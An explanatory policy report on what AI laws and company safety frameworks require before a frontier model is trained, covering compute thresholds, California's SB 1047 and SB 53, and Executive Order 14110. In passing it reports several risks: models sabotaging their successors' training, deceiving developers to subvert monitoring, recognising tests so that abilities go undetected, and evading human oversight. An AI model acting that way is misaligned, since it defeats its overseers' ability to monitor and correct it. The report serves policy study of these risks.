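# What AI laws and company safety frameworks require before a frontier model is trained

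## What is settled before a training run, and what can a rule require at that point?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can write, translate, program and answer questions across many fields. Since 2023, governments and the companies that build these models have written rules meant to keep the models from contributing to catastrophes such as a biological attack or a power grid failure. Most of those rules take effect when a company releases a model. A smaller group takes effect before or at the start of the training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce the model.

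Rules that apply before training can cover decisions that are hard for a developer to change later, and dangers that arise before any customer sees the model. But they are difficult to write because there is no trained model to test yet.

### From raw data to release

A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a structure called the architecture. Training adjusts these numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages, though they overlap in practice.

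Developers first collect an immense number of examples from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some harmful material, including dangerous technical knowledge if they choose. They also decide the architecture, the number of parameters and the amount of computation they will use. The model then learns to predict this data in pretraining, the largest stage, which occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The result is a "base model" that has broad knowledge but has learned little about how to respond appropriately to users.

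In post-training, developers make the base model useful by fine-tuning it on chosen examples and applying reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They typically alternate between this training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. They also add software around the model, such as content filters and tools for browsing the web. Staff may use the system internally for some time before it is released to customers, and updates continue afterwards. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

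Some of these choices are hard to undo once pretraining has begun. A developer who wants a substantially different architecture generally has to start again. Data is nearly as hard to change, because the developer can choose new data for the rest of the run but has no simple way to remove what the model has already learned. The choice of data centre also determines much of the physical security. Post-training is much easier to change. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and developers can repeat it many times. A company can therefore wait until late in development to decide which requests its model should refuse, but a decision to keep certain virology papers out of the training data belongs at the start. A developer can always halt a run, save the weights and resume later, though this causes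 delay and leaves chips idle.

### What can go wrong before release

Theft is the most familiar danger. Someone who copies the weights of a capable model can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring, and no one can recall the copy. The weights become worth stealing during training, so they need protection before the public launch.

Internal use is harder for outsiders to see. A company can have an unreleased model work on the company's own code and research, with access that no customer would have. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic now has a risk category for one danger of such use, "high-stakes sabotage", in which a model with extensive access to sensitive assets manipulates how its successors are trained or deployed.

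A model may also do harm during training. In reinforcement learning, developers can let a model run code and use tools, and reward it by results, so a harmful route to the reward can have real effects before anyone has finished evaluating the model. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of a state bill on frontier models by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists incidents that developers would have to report, including theft of weights, harm from loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Any of these could happen during training, so a rule that applies only at release would come too late. The evidence for these dangers is uneven. Theft of valuable files is a familiar risk, while the committee describes loss of human control as a matter of continuing scientific inquiry and debate.

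### Judging a model that does not exist

A rule that applies before training has to be based on the planned size of the run, the results of tests on earlier models, or forecasts, because the model's behaviour can't be observed yet.

Rules that apply before training usually depend on the size of the run, measured by training compute. This is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), whereas a chip's speed is the number of operations it performs per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 of these chips a week.

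A developer can estimate the total before starting. A common approximation for language models is six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or piece of a word in the training data. A planned model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would therefore need

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

That estimate is above the 10^25 operations at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and below the 10^26 at which a 2023 US executive order required reporting. Companies already make such estimates to budget for chips. Outsiders can check them too. A cloud provider, for example, can see how much computing a customer uses without seeing the model or its data. It is hard to think of another number that a regulator could get so early and verify so easily.

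Heim and Koessler call training compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. They reason that more compute tends to lower a model's loss (its error in predicting data), lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Each of these relationships is loose. Capabilities can jump, or appear to jump, while loss falls smoothly, and risk also depends on who might misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler would use compute as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve scrutiny. They would then use capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, apart from a few precautions, such as strong security during a large run.

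*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The paper also lists ways around them. Better algorithms produce the same abilities with less compute. Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, transfers abilities using little compute. A model can also perform better by using more compute on each answer, which does not add to its training total.

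Post-training has further weakened the link between pretraining and capability. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1%. A year later, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reported that reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that o3 and the older GPT-4o had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3's capability score was 149 and GPT-4o's was 127. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from OpenAI's figures that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He attributes nearly all of the company's progress in that period to post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

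Pretraining has since become important again. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A regulator who watched only pretraining could thus have missed most of the progress for years and then seen it resume there. *Beyond Training* (2026) still defends compute thresholds as an early screen for potentially capable models. That seems right, because although thresholds are a poor way to decide what a particular model needs, they are a reasonable way to decide which developers to question.

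Some companies use effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. Developers infer the size of the adjustment from how much a model's performance has improved. Effective compute tracks ability more closely than raw training compute, but it is harder to measure and outsiders cannot easily check it.

Tests of earlier models provide evidence of how a new model might behave. If they show that the last model could nearly enable a novice to make a biological weapon, a developer has good reason to prepare before training a stronger one. This evidence is most useful when the new model is a small step up from the last. It is less useful for predicting abilities that the earlier model showed no sign of, and any fault in the tests makes it less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which could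 let dangerous abilities go undetected.

That leaves the capability forecast, a prediction of what the new model will be able to do. Developers can predict some things well. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, regards loss as an excellent research tool. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) says that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. For that later stage, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports a run of 100,000 chip-hours in which curves fitted to the early part closely matched the final result. This forecast is useful, but it becomes available only once the run has begun.

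A prediction of a model's general strength also does not identify which dangerous abilities it will have. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is among the people best placed to know. He expects further transformative capabilities as loss falls, but wrote, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

### Six things a rule can demand

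With evidence of this quality, a rule can still require quite a lot before training. Some requirements depend on more foresight than others.

- Notify an authority. The developer tells a government that it plans a run above a certain size. A compute estimate is enough. US Executive Order 14110 required notice of ongoing or planned work on models above 10^26 operations.
- Write a plan. The developer sets down how it will test for severe risks and respond to them. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required such a protocol before training. How much a plan is worth depends on whether the rule sets any standard for its contents.
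- Secure the systems. The developer protects the weights and the computers that hold them, and perhaps keeps the means to shut the model down. This makes sense under uncertainty, since a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars is worth guarding whatever it turns out to do.
- Forecast capabilities. The developer states in advance which dangerous abilities it expects, or when it expects to cross a given level. A compute estimate does not meet this demand.
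- Choose training-time safeguards. These act while the model is being made: filtering the data, for instance, or monitoring what the model does during reinforcement learning. Filtering has to come early to be of much use.
- Refrain from starting. The developer holds off until required safeguards are in place. A promise to do this, or to stop a run already in progress, is a pause commitment.

A decision not to train a model need not depend on predicting a particular danger. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki argues for loss as a shared measure among developers and proposes "common limits" that they would not cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. However, Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so the two companies' losses per token are not comparable. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training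 perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover favour a limit on loss but warn that developers could game it.

A rule may require a company only to notify a regulator of a very large training run and file a plan for it. The company could then start the run the next day without having forecast anything or changed how it trains.

### When the duty applies

The effect of a rule depends on when it applies as well as which safeguard it requires. For example, a before-training duty to protect the model's weights would require the developer to have specified protections in place before the run starts. An inspector could ask for proof on that date, and a developer without it could not lawfully begin. A lifecycle duty would require the developer to keep the weights secure throughout development, release and use. It covers the first day of pretraining, but the developer has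 no separate step to complete before then. A test-triggered duty would require the developer to test the model at intervals during training and strengthen its protections if the results crossed a threshold.

The test-triggered version has the advantage of using evidence from the actual model. But it depends on good tests, and a model halfway through training is difficult to test well. Heim and Koessler say that a thorough evaluation should include fine-tuning and other enhancements, to bring out as much of the pretrained model's ability as possible. A quick check of a raw base model could therefore miss abilities that the finished product will have.

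Company policies mostly rely on tests of this kind. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. It centers on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. For example, if a model reaches Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons, the company promises at least the protections it calls ASL-3, which include misuse classifiers, access controls and security for the weights. Another Anthropic threshold is the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

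Anthropic published the first such framework in 2023, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have followed. The frameworks began as voluntary documents that companies wrote, interpreted and could revise themselves. Laws in California, New York and the EU have since built on them, so a company's own policy may now carry legal consequences.

### The main instruments, 2023 to 2026

- September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.
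- October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI.
- December 2023: OpenAI publishes the first version of its Preparedness Framework.
- May 2024: Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework.
- August 2024: The EU AI Act enters into force.
- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes California's SB 1047.
- July 2025: The European Commission publishes the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.
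- September 2025: California enacts SB 53.
- December 2025: New York enacts the RAISE Act.
- February 2026: Anthropic replaces its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0.
- September 2026: Six AI companies sign a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as reported by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

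## What would California's SB 1047 have required before training?

In 2024, California nearly enacted a list of duties that would have applied before training. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced Senate Bill 1047 on 7 February. Legislators amended it ten times, judging by the dates in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. They passed it in late August, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to Bustamante, who followed the bill for the European Audiovisual Observatory. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

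The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the enrolled version sent to the governor, would have required a developer to secure its systems, build a means of shutting the model down and publish a safety plan before starting to train it. Earlier drafts also called on developers to judge in advance whether the model would be dangerous.

### Which models and which harms

Until 2027, the bill would have applied to a model trained with more than 10^26 operations if the computing also cost more than $100 million. The developer would have calculated that cost itself, using average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training. It could therefore have used an estimate of its planned compute to tell whether the duties applied, and a later fall in prices would not have changed the result.

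The bill targeted the next generation of models, and no model at the time was clearly large enough to reach its threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), put the most advanced models at roughly a tenth of the threshold.

A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model would also have counted as the developer of a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Below that level, the original developer would still have had to plan for what others might do with its model. The Assembly committee doubted that this was possible. OpenAI reported that its models' behaviour began to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, while leaked figures put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens. Someone could therefore make a safe model unsafe with a tiny fraction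 of the computing needed to make them responsible for it under the bill.

From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could have changed both operation counts but not the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation. The committee recognized that if computing became cheap enough, a dangerous model could cost less than $100 million and fall outside the law until legislators acted again.

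The duties all concerned "critical harm", which the bill defined narrowly:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it;
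- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm to which the developer's model had not materially contributed. It also did not cover bias, misinformation or lost jobs.

### The before-training list

The first of the eight items in Section 22603(a) is cybersecurity. The developer would have had to put reasonable administrative, technical and physical protections in place against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification of the model, including by sophisticated attackers such as foreign intelligence services. The protections would have had to be "appropriate in light of the risks associated with the covered model", so the developer would have needed some idea of what it was about to build to decide how much security was enough. It would not have had to write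 that idea down as a prediction.

The bill also required a "full shutdown" capability, meaning the developer had to be able to promptly stop the training run, the finished model, and every copy or modified version under its control. The developer also had to consider whether shutting a model down might disrupt critical infrastructure. The requirement worried people who publish their models' weights for anyone to download, but the sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that it did not cover copies held by others.

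The longest item is a written safety and security protocol. The developer would write it, and it had to contain:

- protections and procedures that, if they worked, would meet the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm;
- requirements objective and detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them;
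- a testing procedure that takes reasonable care to evaluate whether the model, or modified versions of it, would pose such a risk;
- an account of how the tests deal with later modifications, such as fine-tuning, new tools or the removal of safeguards, and with the possibility that someone uses the model to create another dangerous one;
- a detailed description of how the developer will meet its legal duties and put its safeguards in place;
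- the conditions under which it would carry out a full shutdown;
- the procedure for changing the protocol.

The developer would then have had to implement the protocol as written and make named senior staff responsible for compliance. A company that promised a particular test in its protocol and skipped it would have broken the law as well as its own policy.

The developer would also have had to publish the protocol and send the published version to the state's Attorney General. It could have redacted trade secrets, confidential information and anything that would endanger public safety, but the Attorney General could have asked for the full text. The bill did not give the Attorney General power to approve or reject a protocol, and the developer would not have had to wait for a reply or announce the date or size of the run.

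The last item is a catch-all that would have required the developer to take reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm.

Some of the duties that the bill listed as applying before training could not have been finished by then. The developer would have had to review its protocol every year to account for changes in the model's capabilities, keep an unredacted copy for five years after the model went out of public use, and publish a new version within 30 days of any material change. The sponsors' summary describes the whole list as things to do "prior to and during training", which is the sensible reading. The developer would have set up its security, shutdown capability and protocol before the run and then maintained them.

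### Did the list require a forecast, or rules for the training data?

The enrolled text would have required a developer to say in advance how it would test the model, but not to predict the results. If the developer took reasonable care in writing a procedure to find out whether the model could help design a pathogen, it could have complied without knowing the answer.

Developers would still have needed some foresight, because they cannot design a useful test for biological weapons skills, or choose the conditions for a shutdown, without thinking about what might go wrong. The duty to take reasonable care to avoid "producing" a dangerous model would also have covered how the company made the model. Reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law, means doing what a sensible person would do in the same position. If tests of the previous model had come close to showing a dangerous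 ability, a developer that ignored those results when planning the next one would have had trouble meeting that standard.

The case for a duty about training data is weaker, because section 22603 does not require developers to filter the data, keep a record of it or remove dangerous technical material from it. A developer could have filtered its data as one of its protections, or as an "appropriate measure", or relied instead on refusals and misuse filters added later.

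Two provisions of the bill could have made data filtering an expected practice over time, though not as soon as the law took effect. The bill directed courts, when judging reasonable care, to consider how a developer's protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. If most of those companies had begun to remove certain virology papers before pretraining, a company that did not would have had to justify its decision. The bill also required the Government Operations Agency to issue guidance from 2027, which developers would have had to consider but not necessarily follow.

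The enrolled bill also did not order developers to refrain from training. Its one outright prohibition was on using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it exempted use exclusively for training or reasonable evaluation.

### A run of 2 × 10^26 operations

Suppose a company plans a model with 1 trillion parameters and 33 trillion tokens of data. The usual approximation gives

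6 × 10^12 × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 2 × 10^26 operations,

which is twice the threshold. The company then has to check the cost. At top speed an A100 chip performs about 1.1 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so the run would need about 178 million chip-hours. It would cost more than $100 million at any price above 56 cents per chip-hour. Chips rarely run at top speed for long, so the real break-even price would be lower still. Say the company arrives at $150 million. The bill applies.

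By the first day of training, the company would have needed working security controls and the ability to stop the run. It would also have had to finish its safety and security protocol, keep it on file, assign senior staff to enforce it, publish a redacted copy on its website, and send one to the Attorney General. If the company rented its chips, the data centre's operator would have had to collect the company's identity and payment details, assess whether it intended to train a covered model, and be able to shut down the computers it was using.

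The file would not have needed to list expected abilities, describe the training data or include any test results. The developer could also have specified the exact tests later.

Before release, the company would have had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling critical harm. It would also have had to record the specific tests and their results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, take reasonable care to add safeguards, and try to ensure that people could trace the model's actions back to the model. Within 30 days after release, the company would have had to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or a more senior officer. An outside auditor would have checked its compliance every year from 2026.

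The company would have had to complete the same steps before using the model for anything other than training it, reasonably evaluating it or complying with the law, even if it never released the model. For example, it would have had to finish the assessment before staff used the model to write the company's software or to help with research on its successor.

### The exemption that depended on a prediction

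The bill's February draft, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), was much more ambitious. It would have required a developer to determine before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. The developer would have had to allow a safety margin and account for later modifications. Hazardous capabilities included those that would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring them out.

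Under the draft, a developer could make this determination if the new model "will have lower performance" on all the relevant benchmarks than a model already known to be safe. That model could be one below the bill's size threshold that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities, or one that already had a positive determination. The developer then had to certify under penalty of perjury the basis for its determination to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division.

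A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model, but it had to meet a list of duties much like the final one. That list also required the developer not to start training if there remained an unreasonable risk that a person, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm. A company could not apply that test honestly without estimating what the model would be able to do.

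These provisions of the February draft came closer than anything else in the bill's history to a legal duty to forecast capabilities. A developer would have had to address the abilities of a model that did not yet exist, and a favourable answer would have spared it most of the other duties. But the draft did not require a forecast from every developer. A developer had to determine whether it could rule out danger, and it was allowed to conclude that it could not.

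The benchmark test would also probably have mainly helped developers some way behind the frontier, whose models were less worrying. To use it, a developer needed a safe model that was stronger than the one it was about to train, and a company building the strongest model in the world would have had none.

The Legislature's draft of 16 April 2024 changed "shall" to "may", so that a developer would no longer have to consider the question, and renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption". It kept the March version's rule for honest mistakes, which the Senate Judiciary Committee described in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). A developer whose prediction proved wrong would still count as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the other duties. It would lose that protection if it had overlooked a reasonably foreseeable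 risk, such as one that the developer of a comparable model had already identified.

The rule for mistakes did not satisfy business groups. In April, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill's requirements "confusing and infeasible" (CalChamber, 2024). It later told the Assembly committee that the exemption created a "perpetual catch-22", because a developer would have to train the model to find out whether it was dangerous but could not train it until it knew.

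CalChamber's argument went too far, because a developer without an exemption could still train a model under the ordinary duties. But its complaint about evidence was sound, and the Assembly committee agreed. In its June analysis, the committee found it confusing that developers should assess a model before training, "that is, before it exists". It also thought that, since the bill treated all models above a certain size as risky, it made little sense to exempt some of them from the safety duties altogether. The committee removed the exemption, and Wiener accepted the change at the hearing on 18 June, according to the transcript published by CalMatters.

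The same amendments deleted the duty to refrain from starting a risky training run. The committee did not explain why. It discussed the word "refrain" only in connection with release, where it thought the word too weak and replaced it with a prohibition. Deleting the duty was arguably the larger change, because the exemption was optional by then and the duty was the only provision that could have required a developer not to begin training.

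The June text still called for "specific tests" sufficient to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety, described in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. In July, Anthropic (2024) objected that a training run may last several months and that it was impractical to set out every test comprehensively before it started. The August amendments met this objection. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written by Nathan Calvin for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explains that testing can be iterative, so developers would record the specific tests before deployment rather than before training. The amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", partly because models can behave in unexpected ways and nobody can foresee every harm.

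### What would a missed step have cost?

Under the enrolled text, the Attorney General could have sought a civil penalty only for a violation that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety, and only from 2026. A developer that completed a training run without a protocol would therefore have faced no civil penalty if the violation caused no such harm or risk.

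Where a penalty applied, it could reach 10% of the model's training compute cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For the $150 million run, the limits would be $15 million and $45 million. Poor cybersecurity would be the failure before training most likely to lead to a fine. If thieves took the weights because the developer had left them unprotected, the Attorney General could argue that the violation had caused a theft, even if the thieves never used the model.

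The Attorney General could also have sued over any violation of the bill and asked for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. The text did not make this depend on harm. A court might have ordered the developer to adopt a protocol, or perhaps to halt the run until it had one. But Calvin points out that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, a bar he calls "high but reachable when truly necessary". Failing to produce a document might not have met that bar, but failing to protect the weights of a model with dangerous abilities probably would have.

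People disagreed at the time about how much power this left the Attorney General. Tech Policy Press complained that the August amendments allowed the Attorney General to sue only after a model had caused harm. That overstates the change, since the state could still act on an imminent threat or ask for an injunction. Anthropic (2024) warned in a letter to Newsom on 21 August that the Attorney General kept broad authority to enforce the entire bill by injunction before any harm, which it thought could lead to overreach. Anthropic's reading is closer to the text, but the power is smaller than it looks, given Calvin's point about irreparable injury.

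The August amendments reversed the April rules on fines and injunctions. In April, a court could fine a developer up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, without proof of harm, but could grant an injunction only in response to harm or an imminent threat. By August, a fine required harm or a threat, and an injunction no longer expressly did.

A developer that ignored the list would have faced other risks that could matter to a large company, though none was a penalty for starting a run unprepared. An auditor who found the gap would have had to report it, and the developer would have had to publish a redacted version of the report. Employees could have reported the violation to the Attorney General with legal protection against retaliation. If the model later contributed to a disaster, the quality of the protocol would have been evidence of whether the developer had taken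 reasonable care.

### The dispute over acting before harm

Anthropic made the most detailed case against enforcement before harm. In its July letter, it agreed that developers should have a safety protocol but opposed letting the state decide what a good one contained. It argued that AI safety was too young a field and that the state might well be wrong about what prevents catastrophes. As evidence, it said that senior staff, including the chief executive, had spent months on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and still discovered many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch.

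Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Companies would write and publish their own safety protocols, and a company would share liability for a catastrophe if a poor protocol had materially contributed to it. This would give companies a reason to find out which precautions worked, without the state having to know in advance.

This argument has considerable merit when applied to the contents of a protocol, but it is less persuasive as a case for waiting in general. Damages cannot undo mass casualties, and a company may not be able to pay the full amount. The Assembly committee quoted a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that regulation which waits for concrete harm will almost certainly come too late. The sponsors made a similar case in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*. They acknowledged that existing models lacked the extreme capabilities in question,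 but thought precautions had to start early because models trained in the next couple of years might have them.

Anthropic wanted to keep pre-harm enforcement against companies that failed to develop, publish or implement a protocol, made materially false statements about one, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. The August bill appears to have been softer than Anthropic's proposal on the first of these, because a developer with no protocol faced no fine unless harm or an imminent threat resulted. In its letter to Newsom, Anthropic judged that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain.

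OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill on different grounds. It argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were national security matters for federal agencies with the relevant expertise, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. It did not contest the shutdown capability or any other particular step before training. *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (Silicon Republic, 2024) reported Wiener's reply that the company had not criticised a single provision of the bill. That is nearly right, though OpenAI did object to enforcement by state bodies. Its objection would have applied equally to a California law whose requirements began at release.

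CalChamber and its allies wanted the state to regulate risky uses of AI rather than the technology itself. They also feared that developers would be liable for failing to foresee and block other people's misuse. The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" partly addressed that fear. Regulating only uses was harder to accommodate, because a duty that applies before training has to apply to the model.

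Newsom's reasons for vetoing the bill resembled CalChamber's more than Anthropic's. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to choosing models by their cost and size. He thought that smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous and that the public could get a false sense of security. He also criticised the bill for disregarding whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He still wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that "proactive guardrails" should be implemented.

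His first criticism identifies a real weakness of compute thresholds. His other criticisms are hard to reconcile with any duty before training, because a general-purpose model has no users or deployment setting at that stage. A law whose duties depended on where the model was deployed would have had to drop every requirement on the before-training list, including the protection of the weights.

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, released by his office the same day, Senator Scott Wiener complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and had not raised his concerns while there was time to amend it. He also said that voluntary commitments from the industry were unenforceable and rarely worked out well for the public. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz thought the governor had made the bill's duties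 sound heavier than they were. He wrote that they mostly amounted to having a policy, telling the state what it was and following it.

That is a fair description of the protocol requirement, but the security and shutdown duties required more than paperwork. Anthropic nevertheless described SB 1047 as plagued by "prescriptive technical mandates" the following year, when it endorsed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, which relied on disclosure.

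## What do other US laws, orders and bills require before training?

On 30 October 2023, a year before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a lighter measure that required companies to report large training runs while they were still planning them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no later federal order or state law on frontier models has restored that duty. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and New York will do the same from January 2027, but neither law requires them to report individual training runs.

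### Reports on planned runs, 2023 to 2025

Section 4.2 of the executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models. The order defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform, or could easily be modified to perform, very well at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon.

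Nobody can apply that definition to a model that does not exist yet, so the order also set a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data. The Secretary could later change these thresholds. A company could tell from a compute estimate that it had to report.

The reports had to cover three subjects:

- ongoing or planned training, and the physical and cybersecurity protections for the training process;
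- who owned and held the weights, and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done about them.

A company could report on the first subject before training, but it would have little to report on the other two until it had a model.

The order also required reports from anyone who acquired, built or owned a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, roughly the top speed of 320,000 A100 chips. Such a cluster could in theory perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or less than 12 days. The government would have learned who was able to train a very large model, as well as who planned to. The order also told Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their computers to train large models that could be used in cyberattacks.

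Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from companies to judge whether American industry can support national defence. This helps explain why the order required reports but did not require companies to wait for the government to respond before starting a training run.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to developers on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent reporting rule (Federal Register, 2024). A company would have had to email the bureau every quarter if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete response and seven days to answer follow-up questions.

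Suppose a company intended to start a run of 2 × 10^26 operations on 1 September. If it already had the plan on 15 April, it would have reported the run that day, and the bureau could have had answers to its questions by early summer. If the company approved the run only on 20 July, the next reporting date would have been 15 October, six weeks after training began. Runs of this size take long to prepare, so the bureau would probably have heard of most of them in advance. But the rule did not guarantee advance notice, and it had no waiting period, so a company could have begun training before it answered the bureau's questions.

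The rule did not expressly require a capability forecast either. Its list of topics followed the order's, but also covered any other information about safety, reliability or national security. The bureau could have used that open-ended category to ask what a company expected its next model to be able to do.

The programme would have been small. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that complying would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. It wanted the information for both safety and industrial policy, such as deciding whether the government should stimulate the development of models that defence contractors needed.

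The rule was still a proposal when Trump took office. He revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. By then, the federal government had collected information through the survey but had never started the quarterly system.

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2026 sets up a voluntary programme through which developers can show the government advanced models early. The Congressional Research Service describes the order as an expansion of national security oversight that stops short of licensing. According to Mondaq's *Balancing innovation and risk*, the order includes an explicit provision that it does not authorise mandatory licences, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing AI models.

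### California's SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. After the veto, he convened a group of experts to propose a framework for regulating frontier models (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). According to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*, SB 53 drew heavily on the group's recommendations and omitted many of SB 1047's stricter requirements, including those that applied before training. It took effect in January 2026.

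Planning a training run triggers no requirements under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. A company that intends to exceed this threshold therefore qualifies as soon as the run starts. The count includes the original run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by moving most of its compute into post-training.

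The main duties apply only to a large frontier developer, meaning one that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects:

- using national and international standards and industry best practices;
- setting capability thresholds and assessing whether models reach them;
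- applying mitigations based on those assessments;
- reviewing the assessments and mitigations before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- using outside assessors;
- updating the framework;
- securing unreleased model weights;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- making sure through internal governance that staff follow these processes;
- managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

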